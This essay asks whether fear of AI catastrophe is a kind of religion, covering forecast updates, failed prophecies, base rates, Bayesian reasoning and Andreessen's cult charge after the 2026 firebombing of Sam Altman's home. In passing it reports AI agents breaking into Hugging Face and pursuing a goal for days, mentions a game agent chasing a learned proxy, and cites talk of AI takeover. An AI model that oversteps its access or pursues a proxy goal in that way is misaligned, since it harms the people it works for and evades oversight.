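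In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method simple enough to check by hand. It starts from the "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2, meaning twice as fast. The method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, which Kokotajlo put at every five months, and that AI can replace the programmers when the uplift reaches 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

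log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. If the doubling takes only three and a half months, as the group infers from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. If the uplift was really 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo thought possible, it is spring 2030. So the date depends heavily on numbers nobody knows very well, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group may have been subconsciously biased when choosing them. But anybody can change a number and see how the date moves. Miller's followers could also check his arithmetic, but they couldn't measure anything to test whether his starting point was right.

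The latest change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that reality was five months ahead of the original scenario on that measure. All the authors now expect that at some point in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They published quickly, warned that there might be errors and asked for corrections.

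They behaved as forecasters do, changing their estimates in both directions before the date had passed and publishing their misses, including a prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by the middle of 2026. By their estimates, the goal that always seemed to be in the future has also come closer. These habits don't make a forecast correct, and 2027 may turn out to be wrong.

Two things should still worry a sceptic. First, since August the forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically possible. This is reasonable because it separates technology from politics, but it also lets the group blame a wrong forecast on a slowdown. Second, many people in the same circles changed their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano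 thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. They were responding to the same evidence, but friends also influence one another. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

### What happened to Dorothy Martin's followers

People who expect AI forecasters to ignore a failed date are often drawing, knowingly or not, on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She said they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe.

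Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that God had called off the flood because her group had spread so much light. Followers who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers. The psychologists concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief will cling to it when it fails, and try to convert others to reassure themselves. A year after the book appeared, Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and the story became the standard explanation of how religions survive failed prophecies.

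In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed papers of Festinger's to argue that the story is largely false. Martin's group had been recruiting for months. Her chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, sent her messages to flying-saucer clubs and magazines, and Martin clashed with the police over her efforts to convert high school students. After the failure, Kelly writes, Martin recanted and the group broke up.

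The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and another believer spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who came to the door selling cemetery plots, which the book presents as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as eager recruitment.

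Worse, Riecken had become a spiritual authority in the group, known as Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him and, at Riecken's request, gave a speech about why he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the light. Riecken wrote in his notes that he had "precipitated" the scene.

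The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* gives a more cautious view. The historian Aaron Gulyas thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Martin went on channelling extraterrestrials for years under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly answers that only belief in the failed prophecy counts. I think they are both right about different beliefs, but the famous result concerned the prophecy, and Kelly has much stronger evidence on that. Later researchers also mostly failed to repeat the result. For instance, Kelly cites studies of Jehovah's Witnesses which found that failed predictions made recruitment harder.

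So a critic can't assume that AI forecasters will become more fervent if 2027 passes quietly. They might lose interest, as many believers do. It is still useful to distinguish the prophecy from the wider belief, because somebody can drop the year 2027 and go on expecting superintelligence. Revising the date once or twice is reasonable. But if several dates passed and their confidence in the danger never fell, they would begin to resemble Sister Thedra.

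The message about the light may also have a counterpart. If no catastrophe comes, people who warned of one may say their warnings prevented it. They could be right, because that is the purpose of the warnings. To persuade anyone else, they would have to point to a particular law or safety test and show what would have happened without it.

### Converts, apostates and people who just work there

Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith, and took up transhumanism, which filled what Torres calls "a religion-shaped hole". After several years of writing alongside some of the movement's best-known thinkers, Torres left it too and is now an "ardent apostate". Epstein compares the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to a dispute between denominations. Brennan, an insider, says much the same: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran." Brennan has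 often been to parties where about half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct.

Brennan nevertheless objects to treating the TESCREAL movements as one faith. Brennan thinks the acronym helps to point out assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share and outsiders find strange, much as a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting. But Torres tends to write as if everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan also thinks it matters that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone.

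Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and omits the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit. He blamed the lack of serious academic discussion on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the concept is new and increasingly used. Torres also defended the tone, saying that polemic is in the eye of the beholder and that a movement so dangerous and often racist is a good reason to be "a bit upset". That may justify the tone, but it doesn't address the missing history. Growing use of the term also doesn't show that it describes a single movement.

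Many people who worry about AI have never belonged to any such group. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work that led to today's AI, first voiced alarm publicly late in long academic careers. Croft already has a religion. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. More than a third put it at 10% or higher.

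That survey is now three years old, only about 15% of those invited replied, and 5% is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Most respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Even so, it would be unusual for a religion to attract so many AI researchers who held its central belief so weakly.

### Two meanings of "religion"

Whether AI doom is a religion also depends on how religion is defined. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined it as belief in spiritual beings. By this definition, which is close to what most people mean, AI doom is not a religion. A superintelligence would be a physical machine that runs on electricity, and the people who fear it think governments could prevent it by controlling computer chips. Cannon's Mormon transhumanism qualifies as a religion because it includes belief in God.

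The sociologist Émile Durkheim was more interested in what religion does. He defined it as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people in a moral community. Later writers have often left out the sacred things and kept the community, along with meaning, hope and rules for living. Some rationalist and effective altruist circles could reasonably be called religions under such a definition. Their members share a vocabulary and a sense of what matters most, and many pledge a tenth of their income to charity. But football clubs, political parties and the environmental movement also fit this definition fairly well. Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning and purpose in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and adds that if working together for a better world makes a community a religion, "I'm all for religion".

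Critics sometimes use the second definition to prove that something is a religion and then rely on the first to suggest that it is irrational. Van Geuns gives a historical example of how the term's use can shift. In 1904 Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, hoped that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He meant this as a recommendation, because he wanted a science with the influence of a church, whereas Torres, who also connects AI with eugenics, uses "secular religion" as a warning.

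The second definition also applies to groups of people and how they live, not to a prediction. Two researchers may give the same 10% chance of extinction and live very differently. One has moved to Berkeley, lives with other rationalists, gives away a tenth of her salary and has stopped saving for retirement, while the other answered a survey and has not changed how he lives.

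## Whether resemblance to religion counts against a prediction

Most people who call fear of AI a religion want others to believe it less. Thelot (2026) is open about this aim in *The AI Apocalypse*. After drawing parallels between AI doom and Jewish and Christian accounts of the end times, Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less relevant to policy, and that they are interesting mainly for the very old fears behind them.

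Resemblance to religion isn't enough to show that a prediction is false. Thelot describes a standard story in which a corrupt world hears a prophecy, suffers, nearly perishes, is saved and becomes a utopia. One example of the rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. But asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA practised diverting one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

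### Where a belief comes from

People sometimes believe things because they need to. *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, published on Idle Words, suggests that the idea of superintelligence lets committed atheists "rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". If he is right, believers may have adopted the arguments about misaligned goals to justify what they already believed.

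The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of how somebody came to believe it ("genetic" here refers to origins). The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry, but experiments have shown that benzene is a ring.

Even Sigmund Freud, who helped spread the view that religion is wishful thinking, did not treat a belief's origin in a wish as proof that it was false. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he called a belief an illusion if a wish was its main motive, but said that illusions can come true. For example, a girl from an ordinary family may imagine that a prince will marry her, and occasionally one does. Freud thought the Messiah's arrival much less likely, but he judged its likelihood separately from whether the belief was an illusion.

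A belief's origins do matter when we have nothing else to go on. If you learn that a clock stopped at noon some time ago, its hands give you no reason to think that it is noon now, and no reason to think that it isn't. Similarly, showing that a need for meaning produced someone's belief cancels their testimony but doesn't count against the belief. It also doesn't affect evidence that is independent of that person. For example, the game-playing agent ignored the coin and went to where the coin used to be, and its trainers' feelings about death had no bearing on that result.

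But much of the case for AI catastrophe does depend on people's judgment. No experiment yields the probability of extinction. An estimate of 10% or 95% rests largely on someone's sense of how several uncertain steps fit together, which a wish or a fear could easily affect. Suspicion about motives should therefore lower our confidence in the estimates more than in the arguments.

Suspicion about motives should also apply to everyone. People whose fortunes depend on AI have a reason to think it safe, and most of us have a reason to doubt predictions of upheaval, because we would like life to go on as it is. We can check whether a belief changes when the reasons for it change, instead of guessing at motives. The AI Futures Project has moved its predicted dates both earlier and later as its reasons changed, but it has continued to expect superintelligence.

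### Two hundred failed predictions

A better argument for distrusting AI doom is the record of similar predictions. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions that the end of the world was near, mostly on Jewish, Christian or Muslim grounds, none of which came true. In *The AI messiah*, the political scientist Briggs (2022) addressed a similar argument to effective altruists. As Cold Button Issues' blog post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* summarizes it, people have often predicted that superior beings would end or overturn the world, and as far as we know they have always been wrong.

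This is the outside view, which means judging a claim by how often similar claims have proved true, not by its own arguments. It can work extremely well. Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school textbook, and everyone on it, including an expert on such projects, guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished its book after eight years.

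For the end of the world, the outside view gives a low number. An old rule of Laplace's says that if something has happened *s* times in *n* attempts, the chance of it happening next time is roughly (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no successes in 200 attempts, that is

(0 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

Even a half per cent chance of the end of the world matters, but it is far below the estimate most people who worry about AI would give.

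The rule assumes that the next prediction is like the others. Kahneman's colleague knew which projects to compare with the textbook, but there is no agreed comparison class for predictions about AI. If we class them with interpretations of the Book of Revelation, the success rate is 0 out of 200. Scientists who warned about overpopulation also did badly. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Climate scientists did much better. Of 17 projections from early climate models, all correctly predicted warming, and ten got the rate about right. Warnings of nuclear war belong in another class. No such war has happened, but Stanislav Petrov's night shift suggests that it was reasonable to worry about one.

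It seems fairer to group predictions by how people arrived at them than by what they predict. That separates AI forecasts from a preacher's calculations from Bible verses. But AI forecasts also differ from climate models, which rest on well-understood physics and long series of measurements. Nobody has anything comparable for the goals of a future superintelligence.

A student of philosophy and religious studies was harsher in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay on the credibility of apocalyptic claims. The student argued that AI researchers are more like evangelicals than like climate scientists because they have no solid data, expect a sudden break with history instead of the continuation of a known process, and work in a field with a long record of promising too much. In the 1980s, for example, Japan put $850 million into a project to build intelligent computers, which ended in 1992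 having achieved little. The student mainly criticized the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 10% for AI and 0.1% for climate change. The student thought effective altruists should prioritize climate change over AI.

Readers made some good objections. One, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, found it odd to leave out the strong apocalyptic streak in environmentalism. This reader also thought the comparison unfair, because in both fields many smaller predictions had come true but the apocalypse had not. Another pointed out that AI had recently been beating forecasts, such as when a program defeated a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The student accepted that this made the danger somewhat more credible. AI has advanced so much since 2022 that the complaint about broken promises now looks dated. But a good record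 of predicting what AI can do is not evidence that AI will kill us, though it is evidence that very capable AI will arrive.

The student also worried about AI, and the essay ends with the danger of companies handing the economy over to many profit-seeking programs, with no single godlike machine and no sudden takeover. So even in this essay, the likeness to religion counted against only one story about AI danger.

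### Predictions that nobody could record

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes a clever argument about the record of failed predictions. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. We could only observe the failures, so for all we know "doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

This is true of extinction, but it applies to very little of Thelot's list. The earliest case there is Simon bar Giora, a first-century rebel leader whose victories over the Romans made people hope for the Messianic Age, a time of universal peace. People would have noticed if that age or the Second Coming had arrived, and those left behind by the Rapture could have recorded it.

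Some researchers have made a more general claim, that the need to have survived distorts any estimate of risk from the past. They call this the anthropic shadow. In an example from 2010 by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, each period of history has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and life has only a 10% chance of surviving one. If we look only at periods that life survived, the share with an eruption is

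(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors who count eruptions would therefore find them 5.5 times rarer than they really are.

The philosopher Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors also know how long they have survived. If life has a 55% chance of surviving one period, it has only about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten in a row, so anyone who has come through ten should suspect that eruptions are less common than those odds imply. Thomas shows that this effect cancels out the bias that comes from only survivors being able to count past eruptions. Over a long enough history, a plain count is therefore a good guide to how common eruptions are. A commenter on Cold Button Issues had already made much the same argument with a coin and a painted tile, and the blogger never really answered it.

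If Thomas is right, our survival counts against the prophets who said we would be dead by now, because if they had usually been right, we very probably wouldn't be here.

Survival says much less about a new danger. Suppose natural causes had a 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. The chance of our species lasting 200,000 years, roughly its age, would be

e^(−0.00007 × 200,000) = e^(−14) ≈ 1 in 1.2 million

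So the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. But nobody was trying to build superintelligence for almost all of those years, so we can't use the calculation to predict what happens when somebody does.

A more useful test is a prediction that survivors could have confirmed. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would have happened by the end of the century: human life would have ended, civilization would have returned to barbarism after a huge loss of population, or a single government would rule the world. Survivors could have observed either of the last two, but neither happened. Russell was an atheist and a first-rate logician, and he had good reasons to fear nuclear weapons. His failure is a better warning to AI forecasters than two hundred failed prophecies because he reasoned much as they do.

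### The visitors in funny robes

Cegłowski gave his talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", in Zagreb in October 2016. He asked the audience to imagine that people in robes and beads come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. You question them for an hour, and their case is so good that you are completely convinced, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Someone taking the inside view, which looks only at the arguments, should join them, while someone taking the outside view would see a cult.

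Cegłowski had reasons to distrust his own reaction to a persuasive argument. As a young man in Vermont, he listened to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the forest, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who used to read crackpot histories of the ancient world and believe each one until he read the next. The histories contradicted one another, so Alexander concluded that he was too easy to persuade. Cegłowski thought many believers in superintelligence were "freakishly smart" and could out-argue almost anyone. If so, losing an argument to them is weak evidence that they are right.

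The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, accepts in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that looking like a crank is evidence against someone, but only until you have heard the arguments. A doctor may suspect anaemia because a patient is pale, but once the blood test is back, the paleness adds almost nothing. MIRI thinks a good argument "screens off" appearances in the same way. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and we tell them apart by their arguments and results.

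The doctor can trust the blood test, but Cegłowski's point was that he couldn't trust his own judgment of arguments. Results are also hard to get, since nobody can run a trial of superintelligence. The resemblance to religion therefore still matters, as paleness would to a doctor without a reliable test. How much it matters depends on how good you are at spotting a flaw in a long argument about something unfamiliar, and most of us are probably not very good at it.

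Cegłowski opens with the physicists who asked, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could keep itself going, rather than consulting the record of failed apocalypses, and found that it couldn't. Cegłowski points out that they could rely on this calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, which is a reason to give the outside view more weight, but also to feel less safe than the physicists did.

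MIRI gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. You can mock the big shoes of either, so the mockery doesn't show which of them is right. Pointing out that a claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the clown who is wrong. MIRI worries that outside-view arguments are like mocking the shoes, because they work just as well against unusual claims that are true. Such arguments would have led people to bet against the Wright brothers because earlier flying machines had failed, and to laugh at the plant scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that his work would save a billion lives.

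This is fair, but it makes the outside view sound worse than it is. For every Borlaug there must be thousands of people who expect to save the world and don't, so betting against them all would win nearly every time. MIRI accepts missing every "first" when experiments are cheap, but not when one miss could be fatal.

Cegłowski was also suspicious of the grand claim that the whole future of humanity depends on a few programmers who happen to be alive now. MIRI agrees that this is surprising but notes that turning points have happened before, as with farming and industry. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander answers a similar objection. He uses 7%, roughly the share of all the people who have ever lived who are alive today, as a measure of how surprised you should be if the end comes in your lifetime. He adds that this is not the probability that it will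 come.

A commenter on *The AI messiah* argued that people who work on AI risk clearly think better than most millenarians because they invite criticism and check how accurate their estimates are. The commenter belongs to that community and may be biased, but outsiders can also check forecasting records.

### How much a religious look should change a belief

Cegłowski and MIRI could agree to use Bayes's theorem, the rule for changing a belief in response to evidence, though they might disagree about which numbers to put into it. The evidence here is that the warning looks religious. How much that should change someone's belief in the warning depends on how often true warnings look religious compared with false ones.

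Suppose you start by thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Imagine 1,000 warnings of this quality, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. If 70% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones look religious, that makes 70 true and 810 false warnings with a religious look. The chance that a religious-looking warning is true is then

70 / (70 + 810) ≈ 8%

So your belief falls from 10% to 8%, a small drop. If only 30% of true warnings look religious, it falls to 30 / (30 + 810), or about 4%.

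| Religious look if the danger is real | Religious look if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 70% | 90% | 8% |
| 30% | 90% | 4% |
| 8% | 90% | 1% |

To get down to 1%, you would have to think that a real threat to humanity would almost never attract prophets, converts and talk of the end times, which is hard to believe. Nuclear weapons are a real threat, and Hal Lindsey interpreted the Book of Revelation as describing them. The physicists called their first test Trinity. The anthropologist Steve Rayner, in an abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, argued that modern warnings of catastrophe are presented as scientific but keep the traits of older prophecies, such as a force beyond human control and a demand that people reform. If this is true of such warnings in general, their resemblance to religion does little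 to separate the true ones from the false.

A reader of Briggs's post suggested that AI risk may be real, but so strange and poorly understood that people describe it with the stories they already know, which in a Christian culture are about a messiah. Briggs called this an underrated response, though he still considered the match with messianic prophecy an exceptional coincidence at the very least.

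There is a case for a number lower than 70%. When scientists found in the 1980s that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments restricted the chemicals with little need for prophets. AI also comes with promises that ozone depletion and nuclear weapons do not. Cegłowski counted four routes to immortality, the oddest of which is to persuade whoever runs our simulated universe to restore us from a backup. MIRI answers that if AI is as important as people say, it would be odd if nothing extreme followed. A technology powerful enough to kill everyone might well be powerful enough to cure most diseases, but this explains the promises of medical advances better than the promise of being restored from a backup.

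About 70% therefore seems more reasonable than 30%, but nobody has counted, and a critic who says 30% isn't making a logical error.

One easy mistake in this calculation is to treat the religious features as independent. A critic might list five of them and apply the 70% and 90% to each, which would lower the probability from 10% to about 3%. But the features tend to occur together. Someone who hopes for immortality is more likely to feel urgency and to have a favourite prophet, so the fifth feature is much weaker evidence than the first. Another mistake is to count the resemblance twice, which happens if you arrived at the 10% partly because the prediction sounded like a cult's.

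Thelot's conclusion about policy doesn't follow from any row of the table. A 4% chance of losing everything would still deserve a government's attention. Cegłowski was right to warn against people who multiply enormous stakes by tiny probabilities until they can justify anything, but 4% is too large for that warning to apply.

### Hughes's four habits

The sociologist James Hughes suggested that people who worry about catastrophe should use the likeness to examine themselves. In his chapter *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, part of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he separates the fear of nuclear war, which could really happen, from the fear of a prophesied supernatural event. But he doubts that many people can think calmly about either the end of the world or a future without death. He advises them to watch for four habits:

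- utopian optimism
- apocalyptic pessimism
- fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome
- messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part in saving the world

Attitudes that resemble religious ones are easy to find in AI. Ray Kurzweil insists that technological progress has continued undisturbed through wars, plagues and depressions, a view that is both optimistic and fatalistic. A company is somewhat messianic if it believes it must build superintelligence first because everyone else is careless.

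Hughes accepts that these habits sometimes lead people to the right conclusion. He considers the fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 entirely warranted. Some individuals do change history, and humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. He advises looking for the facts and analyses that would undermine your favourite reaction, and describes this as a kind of cognitive therapy.

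He also thinks apocalyptic feelings can be useful. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software would mistake 2000 for 1900 because it stored years as two digits. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and other people bought generators, guns and tinned food. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, and very little happened on 1 January 2000. Many analysts believe the repairs prevented serious failures, though others still dispute how much of the spending was necessary. If that date is included in a list of failed doomsdays, it counts against the people who gave the warning, even if their warning prevented the disaster.

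Apocalyptic fear had a worse effect in Hughes's other example. He argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it helped shift American money towards bioterrorism and away from natural epidemics, which he considered more likely and more deadly. Twelve years before Covid-19, he wondered whether people had too little apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues.

According to Hughes, people with any of the four habits tend to underrate politics. The optimist and the fatalist see no need for it, and the messianist would rather win admirers than a majority for a policy. By that test, someone who says superintelligence is coming whatever anybody does is more like the believers waiting for the Rapture than Yudkowsky, who wants a law against superintelligence, is.

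## The cult accusation in the political fight over AI

Hughes hoped people would look for religious habits in their own thinking, but in politics they mostly look for them in their opponents. Since 2023, one prominent technology investor has called people who fear AI a cult, another has linked them with the Antichrist, and the head of Anthropic has made a milder version of the charge against people who share many of his worries.

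### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

On 30 May 2023 several hundred people, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A week later Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The essay is mostly cheerful. It says early on that AI is not the killer robots of the movies, and it promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". It then tries to explain why so many people are frightened of AI.

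Andreessen borrows an idea that economists took from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In the fight over AI, he says, the Baptists are people who really believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from smaller competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the American banking reform of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and left the same banks much larger.

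This is a serious argument, and someone who fears AI can accept it. As Andreessen himself says, large companies can bend a law to their advantage even if the danger it addresses is real.

He also says that attacking people's motives isn't enough, but he replies only briefly to the claim that AI could kill everyone. He argues that AI is not alive, so it can't want anything, any more than a toaster can. He also argues that believers can't say what would prove them wrong or how we would know we were getting close to the danger. The complaint about testing has some merit. The toaster comparison doesn't help his case much, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive either and pursued a goal for days.

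Andreessen then returns to motives, suggesting that people who build AI and also warn about it are boasting. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He says professional AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". He also says the movement as a whole has become a cult, and notes that California has had others, including the Manson Family and Heaven's Gate.

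To show this, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI into it in square brackets. He adds "the arrival of AI" to the mention of a coming transformation of society, and "AI bans" to the mention of a new, purified world after the disaster. "AI bans" fits badly, because a world with them would be much like the one we had a few years ago.

Andreessen's explanations cover nearly everyone who warns about AI. He says that sincere believers are in a cult, that those paid to warn are bootleggers, and that those who build AI are showing off. Each explanation is probably true of someone, but he could dismiss people warning about a real danger in the same way. The critic Alan Jacobs, who published notes on Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill us all, but still complained that shouting about cults doesn't answer the question. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen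 never examines his own motives, although he will be much richer if AI succeeds.

Andreessen writes that the cult's "extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society". He argues that companies should build AI as fast as they can, and that open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, should face no regulatory barriers. He accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, but thinks existing laws and AI-assisted defences can deal with that. He thinks the greatest risk is that China gets ahead.

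He wasn't alone. The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter that takes the danger seriously, named Yann LeCun, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who saw an "overblown millenarian panic", though the phrase is the newsletter's. *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay in The Economist, said that the backlash against the AI-risk "cult" was "turning into its own religion of the engineers". The comparison is understandable, since Andreessen calls the development of AI a moral obligation, expects it to cure all diseases and take us to the stars, and ends by declaring its engineers heroes, "every one".

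### The attack on Altman's home

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives and their addresses, and told the guards there that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The authorities say he had written about AI's risk to humanity and had travelled to the city to kill Altman (Associated Press, 2026).

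He faces state and federal charges. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best", in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward says the defendant was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. At that point no court had decided what he did or why.

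His fear of AI is fairly well documented. In a podcast interview recorded in January he called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence, and he had discussed violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI chat server, according to Religion News Service. But he seems to have had little to do with any organisation. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) carried a statement from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. The group condemned the attack and said his only involvement was joining its public chat server about two years earlier and posting 34 messages.

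Tech Policy Press asserts that this mindset "led him to attack", which no one has established. If he did it, he may have acted from fear, illness, or a fear that the illness made much worse, and a trial may not be able to determine which.

### Who is responsible

On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. He had warned in 2023 that cults find it hard not to cross the line into violence, so he probably felt vindicated. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) says other Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

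Manson is a poor comparison. He sent his followers to kill, and a jury convicted him of murder. ABC7 San Francisco's report of the prosecutors' allegations doesn't mention anyone telling Moreno-Gama to do anything. American law also protects speech unless the speaker means to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Saying that superintelligence will kill everyone falls far short of that standard, so the claim of legal responsibility looks very weak.

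Moral responsibility is harder to dismiss. Tech Policy Press argues that less apocalyptic language could help prevent violence against the technology industry. Besides the Altman case, it cites the Zizians, a "cult-like group" linked to six deaths. The group came from the fringes of the rationalist movement but had fallen out with the mainstream years before. It's reasonable to conclude that talk of the end of the world attracts some unstable people, and that people who talk about it should choose their words carefully and speak out against violence.

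A demand that they stop would be much stronger. Anyone who discovered a real danger to humanity would have to keep quiet about it in case somebody reacted badly. Andreessen's own writing would also break the rule. In an October 2023 manifesto, he wrote that deaths AI could have prevented, if nobody had held it back, are "a form of murder". A disturbed reader could draw a terrible conclusion about people who campaign for regulation, and it would be unfair to blame Andreessen for that.

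Yudkowsky replied at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He starts by distinguishing an attack in the night from the force used by a well-run state, which people can predict and avoid. They know, for example, that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. He wants a treaty, backed by state force of this kind, that would gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

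He then argues that violence by individuals couldn't stop superintelligence anyway, just as blowing up one laboratory wouldn't. Even if the head of Google DeepMind decided to shut it down, Google would replace him. Closing a coal-fired power station reduces climate damage somewhat, but ending 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity. He thinks everyone would still die, slightly later. He writes that "Sam Altman is not the One Ring", referring to the ring in Tolkien's novel whose destruction brings down the whole enemy empire.

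Yudkowsky says that being certain of the danger makes no difference, because killing puppies won't cure your child's cancer, however sure you are of the diagnosis. One reader objected that the attacker probably didn't think like that. He may have believed that Altman was helping to cause the race and that removing him would gain time, which is more like killing smokers to prevent cancer. That analogy does seem closer, but Yudkowsky's point about replacements answers it, because removing Altman would gain very little time.

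Others doubted his claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often. One argued that violent revolutionaries who win can later hide or justify what they did, which distorts the record. A reader who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. He thought a firebombing was more like a protest than like an uprising.

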